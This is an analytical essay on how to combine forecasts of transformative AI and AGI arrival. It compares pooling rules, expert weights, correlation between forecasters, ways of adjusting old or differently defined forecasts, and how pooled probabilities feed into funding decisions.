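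Extremising does something peculiar to a timeline. The median stays where it is, and the rest of the curve moves closer to it. Here is the effect on the five judgements, pooled with the geometric rule:

| *a* | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no change) | 24% | 57% | 88% |
| 1.5 | 15% | 61% | 95% |
| 2.5 | 5% | 67% | 99% |

The formula treats 50% as the neutral starting point, so several independent forecasts that each give TAI by 2030 a substantial chance, but less than 50%, can combine into a forecast that it is unlikely. This seems odd. *Average probabilities, not log odds* shows how much the starting point matters. If two experts begin at 50% and independent evidence moves each of them to 25%, the combined probability is 10%. If they begin at 10% and move up to 25%, the combined probability is 50%.

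One can therefore extremise away from a different baseline, whose log odds are *b*:

new log odds = *b* + *a* × (pooled log odds − *b*)

With Davidson's 6% as the baseline for 2030 and *a* = 1.5, the 24% rises to 40% instead of falling to 15%. Forecasters would need to know what their colleagues initially believed and how independent their evidence was, and for TAI they know neither.

Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar suggest that the best amount of extremising should increase with the number, expertise and diversity of the forecasters, and decrease if they work together, share sources or face a hard problem. Forecasting TAI is a hard problem, and the people in the review read much of the same material. There is therefore little reason to extremise their forecasts by much, and Epoch AI did not do so.

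### Evidence from resolved questions

Researchers have tested these rules on large sets of questions with known answers. *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model* (Satopää, Baron and colleagues, 2014) tested a rule that averages log odds and then extremises the result. The rule was more accurate than several widely used alternatives when applied to forecasts that more than 1,300 experts made of 69 geopolitical events.

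Results from 899 yes-or-no questions on Metaculus are similar. The table shows the typical probability, in the sense of a geometric mean, that each rule gave to what actually happened:

| Rule | More weight on recent forecasts | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 67.6% | 64.5% |
| Median | 68.3% | 65.8% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 69.1% | 66.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised | 70.5% | 67.6% |

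The geometric mean of odds beats the linear pool, but by less than two percentage points. Giving more weight to recent forecasts helps more than changing the pooling rule. The extremised figures overstate the benefit of extremising, because they use the value of *a* (about 1.5) that worked best on these same questions. On a slightly smaller set of questions, a value of 2.5 did worse than no extremising. Metaculus forecasters were underconfident mainly before 2020, so a correction based on their older forecasts might now reduce accuracy.

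Linear pooling can also be more accurate than log-odds pooling. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026) combined weaker AI forecasters in pairs, with weights learned from earlier questions. In one case study, linear pooling was more accurate for all 28 pairs. The best rule therefore seems to depend on the forecasters and the kinds of mistakes they make.

*Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2022) found that simple averaging improved forecasts almost entirely by cancelling random errors. Prediction markets and more complex statistical methods also reduced bias and made better use of evidence that only some forecasters had.

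It is unclear how far any of this applies to TAI. The questions in that analysis were open for 180 days at most, and researchers could use hundreds of answers to check which rule worked. TAI can arrive only once. Forecasters may also disagree about it for different reasons. Two people forecasting TAI may know the same facts about AI and disagree about what they imply, rather than knowing different facts, as people forecasting an election may do about the candidates.

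The best evidence on long-range forecasts comes from *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023). The researchers scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 of which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, and forecasts made in 1997 of which borders would change, over periods of up to 25 years. Specialists did better than generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and accuracy declined with time. This shows that some long-range forecasts contain useful information, but the samples were small, and the researchers deliberately chose slow-changing topics that gave forecasters a fair chance, whereas AI has changed quickly.

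Pooling also can't remove an error that all the forecasters share. AI Impacts' respondents and LEAP's experts both expected a long wait before AI solved a problem like the Riemann hypothesis, so any weighted average of their forecasts would still have implied that a solution in 2026 was unlikely.

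## How much weight to give each forecast

Every pooling rule needs weights, and nobody can calculate them for TAI from past results, so someone has to judge how far to trust each forecast and how much of it repeats the others. Forecasts of different events, or made in different years, also need adjusting before averaging.

### The weights Epoch AI's staff chose

Eight members of Epoch AI's staff rated how likely each model was to be essentially right and how likely each forecaster was to be well calibrated. Epoch AI scaled each person's answers to add up to 1, separately for models and judgements, and then averaged them:

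| Forecast | Average weight | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.83 |
| Semi-informative priors | 0.28 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| Phase transitions | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Insights-based model | 0.03 | 0 | 0.15 |
| Whole brain emulation | 0.03 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Samotsvety | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Metaculus | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.47 |
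| Karnofsky | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.25 |
| AI Impacts survey | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.18 |

Epoch AI describes its team as split between people who gave inside-view and outside-view models equal weight and people who preferred the inside view. Respondent 5 fits neither description, having put 0.79 on the three outside-view models. Respondent 3 put 0.83 on biological anchors alone. Using each person's weights in a linear pool of the printed figures gives very different forecasts:

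| Weights for the five models | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondent 3 | 7% | 41% | 69% |
| Average of all eight | 6% | 29% | 51% |
| Respondent 5 | 5% | 16% | 33% |

TAI probably arrives this century under respondent 3's weights, but probably doesn't under respondent 5's. The other six respondents' weights give a 25% to 38% chance that it arrives by 2050.

The weights matter much less for the judgements. Pooling the judgements by the geometric mean of odds gives a 54% to 59% chance of transformative AI by 2050, depending on which staff member's weights are used. The weight on Cotra's forecast varied almost tenfold, but this hardly affected the result because the five forecasts were fairly close together.

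Scaling the weights to add up to 100% also discards information about how much someone trusts the models overall. Someone who gives biological anchors a 40% chance of being right and semi-informative priors 20% ends up with the same weights as someone who says 4% and 2%, even though the second person thinks both models are almost certainly wrong. Calibration is also only part of what makes a forecaster useful. If it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days are more likely to be wet.

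### How independent the forecasts are

Epoch AI noticed that staff who gave more weight to biological anchors also tended to give more to Cotra's personal forecast, which relies on the same model. Karnofsky's forecast also overlaps with others on the list, so anyone who counts it alongside its sources is counting some of the same evidence twice. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* examined the nine in-depth pieces behind his forecast and found that only three gave dates for TAI.

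The formula for correlated benchmark results applies to forecasts too. If each forecast's error has variance σ² and any two errors have correlation ρ, the average of ten has an error variance of σ²(1 + 9ρ)/10, against σ²/*m* for *m* independent forecasts. Setting the two equal gives:

*m* = 10 / (1 + 9ρ)

If the correlation between forecasts' errors (ρ) is 0.3, ten forecasts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and if it is 0.4, they are worth 2.2. Asking more people barely helps, because with ρ at 0.4 even a thousand forecasts are worth no more than 2.5 independent ones.

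Kahn (2012), in *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities*, derives the same formula for probabilities and gives an example in which two slightly overconfident forecasters start from 50% and move to 70% and 80%. The combined probability is 76% if their forecasts are almost perfectly correlated. It rises to 88% if the forecasts are independent, because each forecaster then has evidence that the other lacks.

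In Kahn's model, *m* is also the factor by which to extremise the average away from the starting probability. Suppose ten well-calibrated people all started at 10% for TAI by some date and all moved to 30%. If they have the same evidence, the combined forecast is 30%. It rises to 41% if ρ is 0.7, 68% if ρ is 0.4, and almost 100% if their evidence is fully independent. Nobody has measured ρ for TAI forecasters, and doing so would take many resolved questions of the same kind, so it would be reckless to treat their agreement as strong extra evidence.

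Forecasts can become correlated without anyone making a mistake. *Combining Combined Forecasts* (2024) studies experts who talk to each other before reporting, and finds that this changes the precision of their average even if they are all unbiased and equally well informed. Suppose ten people have equally good, independent estimates, and nine of them read the tenth's and move halfway towards it. The tenth person's estimate then makes up 55% of the average, which is only about as precise as the average of three independent estimates.

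Cotra had something like the tenth person's role in 2022. *Deference on AI timelines* reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the Effective Altruism Forum and a related site, LessWrong, named the people they relied on most for AI timelines. Respondents named Cotra and themselves most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. They were volunteers, and some may have overestimated how independently they had formed their views. One commenter on the results admitted that even an apparently independent view owed a lot to having heard Cotra's and Kokotajlo's dates.

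Forecasters also defer to each other today. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated from staff surveys at Anthropic that coding uplift (minus 1) was doubling about every 3.6 months. Kokotajlo used five months instead, partly out of respect for Lifland's and Greenblatt's opinions. In the group's simple formula, this moves the forecast date for the Automated Coder about six months later. Kokotajlo and Lifland therefore agree partly because they listened to each other, which is sensible for forecasters but makes their agreement less informative to everyone else.

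### Is the field an echo chamber?

One reader of Epoch AI's review thought most of the forecasts came from an echo chamber and so gave much more weight to outside-view models such as semi-informative priors. The reader also pointed out that Karnofsky and Cotra influenced each other through conversation, and that Metaculus and Samotsvety forecasters had already taken biological anchors into account.

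Grouping the forecasts shows how much such a correction could change the average. A plain average of all ten probabilities for 2050 is 37%. If biological anchors and the five judgements form one group, the outside-view models another and brain emulation a third, giving each group equal weight lowers the average to 29%. But this gives brain emulation a third of the total weight, while none of Epoch AI's staff gave it more than 7% of the weight among the models. A forecast can be independent of the others because it leaves out the most useful evidence, so independence alone is a poor reason to trust it.

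Forecasters may also agree because they share the same evidence. *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (2021) gives the example of financial consultants who base their advice on the same dataset. If the data are good, the consultants can all be right, though a client should count the data only once. *Partial Information Framework* (2015) tested a method meant to find forecasters with useful private information. The method beat averaging the log odds by 17% to 21% when events had become fairly predictable, but by only about 2% when they were still very uncertain and the forecasters probably had little useful information between them. An average may therefore be a reasonable summary of what TAI forecasters know, even if they all know much the same things.

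It is hard to tell shared evidence from shared opinion. In a discussion of *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, one commenter warned that people who hear a date with technical reasons may think the reasons persuaded them when they are just trusting the speaker. Sam Clarke, who wrote up the deference survey, admitted to doing this often.

METR publishes its time horizons and methods, so others can examine the evidence behind forecasts that rely on them. They can examine less of the evidence in METR's report on Anthropic, because the company redacted much of the most informative part. The AI Futures Project, Mowshowitz and Christiano all updated their forecasts in November in response to that report, and if it overstates the acceleration, they will all be wrong in the same direction. Together, their updates should count as little more than one piece of evidence,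 however good the report is.

### Putting two forecasts on the same basis

Two forecasts from 2026 seem very hard to reconcile. In August, Halstead of the AI Futures Project gave an 80% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2035, if AI development goes as fast as technically feasible. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that in the spring, LEAP's median expert gave AGI a 25% chance by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. We can compare the two by converting both into the probability that AGI as LEAP defines it will exist by the end of 2039, allowing for deliberate slowdowns.

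The LEAP forecast is easy to convert. Dropping its assumption that AGI arrives this century lowers it to 20%. The question didn't ask panellists to assume that AI development continues at full speed, so their answers presumably already allow for slowdowns.

Halstead's forecast needs more work. It put the chance of AC at 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. If the curve keeps flattening, the chance might reach 85% by January 2040. AC is an easier milestone than AGI, so the next step is to adjust for the gap between them.

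Halstead's own adjustments to the model limit the gap between AC and TED-AI. Each simulation gets a maximum gap of two, five or ten years, or no maximum, with equal probability. The gap is therefore at most ten years in at least 75% of simulations, and at most five years in at least half. If AC arrives by January 2030, TED-AI follows by January 2040 at least 75% of the time. If AC arrives in the five years after that, TED-AI makes it at least half the time:

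0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 55%

The chance of TED-AI by January 2040 is therefore at least 55%, if the maximum gap doesn't depend on when AC arrives. It can't be higher than the 85% for AC, so 70% is a reasonable guess.

LEAP's AGI has to meet a lower standard than TED-AI, but it also has to be affordable and on sale, and most panellists have to agree that it exists. If these differences together add two years, the probability falls to perhaps 65%.

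The last adjustment is for pacing the frontier, which the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Such a slowdown is a serious possibility. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that a security breach involving the AI company Hugging Face led OpenAI to pause training its own models, and that Altman said afterwards that developers might have to pace progress. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay superintelligence until 2040.

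Suppose there is a 30% chance of a substantial slowdown, and that it would reduce the chance of AGI by the end of 2039 from 65% to 35%. The overall probability is then 0.7 × 65% + 0.3 × 35%, or 56%:

| | Halstead | LEAP's experts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point for 2039 | 85% (AC, full speed) | 25% (AGI, if it arrives this century) |
| Including the chance of no AGI this century | 85% | 20% |
| Converting AC to LEAP's AGI | 65% | 20% |
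| Allowing for a slowdown | 56% | 20% |

The adjustments shrink the gap between the forecasts from 60 percentage points to 36. The remaining gap probably reflects real disagreement about AI, since LEAP's experts expected progress on METR's tasks to slow sharply. The adjustments also lower the simple average from 55% to 38%. The geometric mean of odds for the adjusted forecasts is 36%, so the adjustments matter far more here than the choice of pooling rule.

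Several of these numbers are guesses, and the slowdown figures are the hardest to justify. Governments and companies are more likely to slow AI down if it is advancing quickly, so if a slowdown happens, AGI may already have been close, in which case 35% is too low. A reader of the AI Futures Project's August update asked for a companion forecast of government policy and company decisions, which would at least give these guesses a better basis.

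### Old forecasts

One problem with an old forecast is that it may include probability for years that have already passed. This is easy to fix. In Epoch AI's version of Samotsvety's forecast, AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2024, 28% by 2030 and 60% by 2050. Drawing a straight line between the first two figures gives about 16% by 2026. If AGI has not arrived by then, the chance that it arrives by 2050 becomes (60 − 16)/(100 − 16), or 52%.

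This correction moves the forecast later, while most people who updated their forecasts in 2026 moved them earlier. It accounts for the fact that AGI has not arrived but ignores everything else that has happened since January 2023. Presenting the corrected figure as Samotsvety's current view would therefore be misleading.

New evidence can make even recent forecasts outdated. In the first three months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AC moved about a year and a half earlier. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), Cotra looks back at predictions made that January for the rest of the year, and the one for METR's 50% time horizon already looked clearly too cautious by early March. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) warns that survey results only a few years old may no longer be valid. It also quotes a median of 2061 from AI Impacts, although a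 newer survey had already given 2047.

One could halve a forecast's weight for every year of its age. In December 2026, LEAP's May forecast would then keep about 67% of its weight, AI Impacts' December 2024 survey 25% and Samotsvety's forecast 7%. If weights halved every two years instead, Samotsvety's would keep 26%. There is no good way to choose between these rates, and both give more weight to people who publish often. The AI Futures Project updates its forecasts every few months, while someone who still expects AGI in 2070 has little reason to publish the same date again.

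Rerunning old models with current inputs and asking people for new forecasts is better than discounting old forecasts by age. Discounting makes sense when neither is possible. The weights published by Epoch AI's staff still show how weighting works, but the pooled dates based on them are too old to use as current forecasts.

### Alternatives to expert weights

Weighting forecasts equally avoids arguments about whom to trust. Applied to Epoch AI's five models, equal weights give a 20% chance of TAI by 2050 and 44% by 2100, so the median falls after 2100. But you still have to decide what counts as a separate forecast. If Davidson had published the calendar-year, research and compute versions of semi-informative priors as three models, that approach would have received three shares of the weight instead of one. Equal weighting also counts a forecast as much as one that is obviously better.

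If forecasters are weighted by their track records, the weights depend on how one counts their successes. If the experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament start with equal weight, their results on its four AI questions raise the experts' share to 98% if the questions count as independent, and to about 74% if they count as one result. The tournament's combined probability of AGI by 2050 would then be 45% or 39%, respectively, compared with 33% under equal weights.

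More data would help us learn how to weight forecasters, but might not be enough. *Sample Complexity of Forecast Aggregation* (2022) proves that the number of resolved cases needed to learn the best way to combine experts' forecasts can grow exponentially with the number of experts, because their information may be correlated in any pattern. If their information is independent once the outcome is known, the number of cases needed doesn't depend on the number of experts, and halving the acceptable error takes about four times as many cases. TAI forecasters have no resolved cases of TAI, and their information is clearly not independent.

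A single model with uncertain parameters accounts for some of this overlap directly. In the AI Futures Model, all the milestones depend on the same growth in computing power, so slow growth in a simulation delays them all. Users can also see which assumptions matter. The AI Futures Project says the biggest source of disagreement between Kokotajlo and Lifland about progress after AC was how fast AI's research taste improves. Kokotajlo's median for that parameter was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. For the arrival of AC itself, Lifland guessed that the main difference outside the model was intuition.

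But varying a model's parameters can't reveal an error in its structure. When the AI Futures Project replaced the *AI 2027* model, its forecast for full automation of coding moved three to five years later. Halstead thought the new model was overconfident too. The group now combines three ways of estimating when coding will be fully automated, and each author chooses their own weights for them. This helps, but it brings back the original problem of choosing weights.

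Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios. They compare AGI with a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing how likely it is. Plans should include triggers for reconsidering them, such as AI completing several-week software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They also point out that a decision-maker who knows an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a given policy would change that chance. Forecasts of what would happen under different policies would be more useful.

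Scenarios work well for finding measures that would help in many possible futures, but dividing a budget between them still requires weights.

The remaining option is to publish the spread of forecasts without pooling them. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *Broad Timelines* that no single date can convey a forecast such as the one Kokotajlo made earlier in 2026. Kokotajlo put the chance of transformative AI arriving at 28% in the current US presidential term, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that and 24% later. Anyone who planned only for the next term, the most likely one, would be ignoring outcomes with a combined probability of 65%.

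*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* found that about half the variation in its experts' forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. A typical expert's range therefore leaves out about half the variance. It would have to be about 40% wider to include it, assuming the combined distribution has a similar shape to the individual ones.

Showing the full spread of forecasts is honest, but readers still have to decide how to use it. Ord worries that government ministers will take a wide range as permission to believe whichever date they prefer. They can't responsibly do that, just as a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year can't responsibly plan as if it won't.

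### When a pooled number helps

A pooled probability is most useful when a decision depends on whether AGI arrives before a particular date. Ord gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is about a one in five chance that transformative AI will arrive first. If that would make the book worthless, its expected value falls by 20%. Writing it is still the better choice if, without transformative AI arriving first, it would do more than 1.25 times as much good as a project that takes effect immediately.

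The weights matter only when the forecasts would lead to different decisions. Suppose a foundation could set up a research institute that would be useful only if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2039. If the chance of AGI by then is *p*, the institute's value without AGI has to be at least 1/(1 − *p*) times that of a project with immediate benefits. That is 1.25 times with the adjusted LEAP forecast of 20% and about 2.3 times with Halstead's adjusted 56%. If the institute would be worth three times as much, it is the better choice under both forecasts, and the foundation doesn't need to pool them.

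If the institute is worth 1.8 times as much, the two forecasts lead to different decisions. The equal-weighted linear pool of 38% favours the institute, because at that probability the institute needs to be worth only about 1.6 times as much. The linear pool suits this kind of choice because expected value is an average, with each forecast weighted by the chance that it is right. The foundation would reject the institute if it gave Halstead's forecast more than about two-thirds of the weight, so it only has to decide whether it trusts that forecast more than about twice as much as LEAP's.
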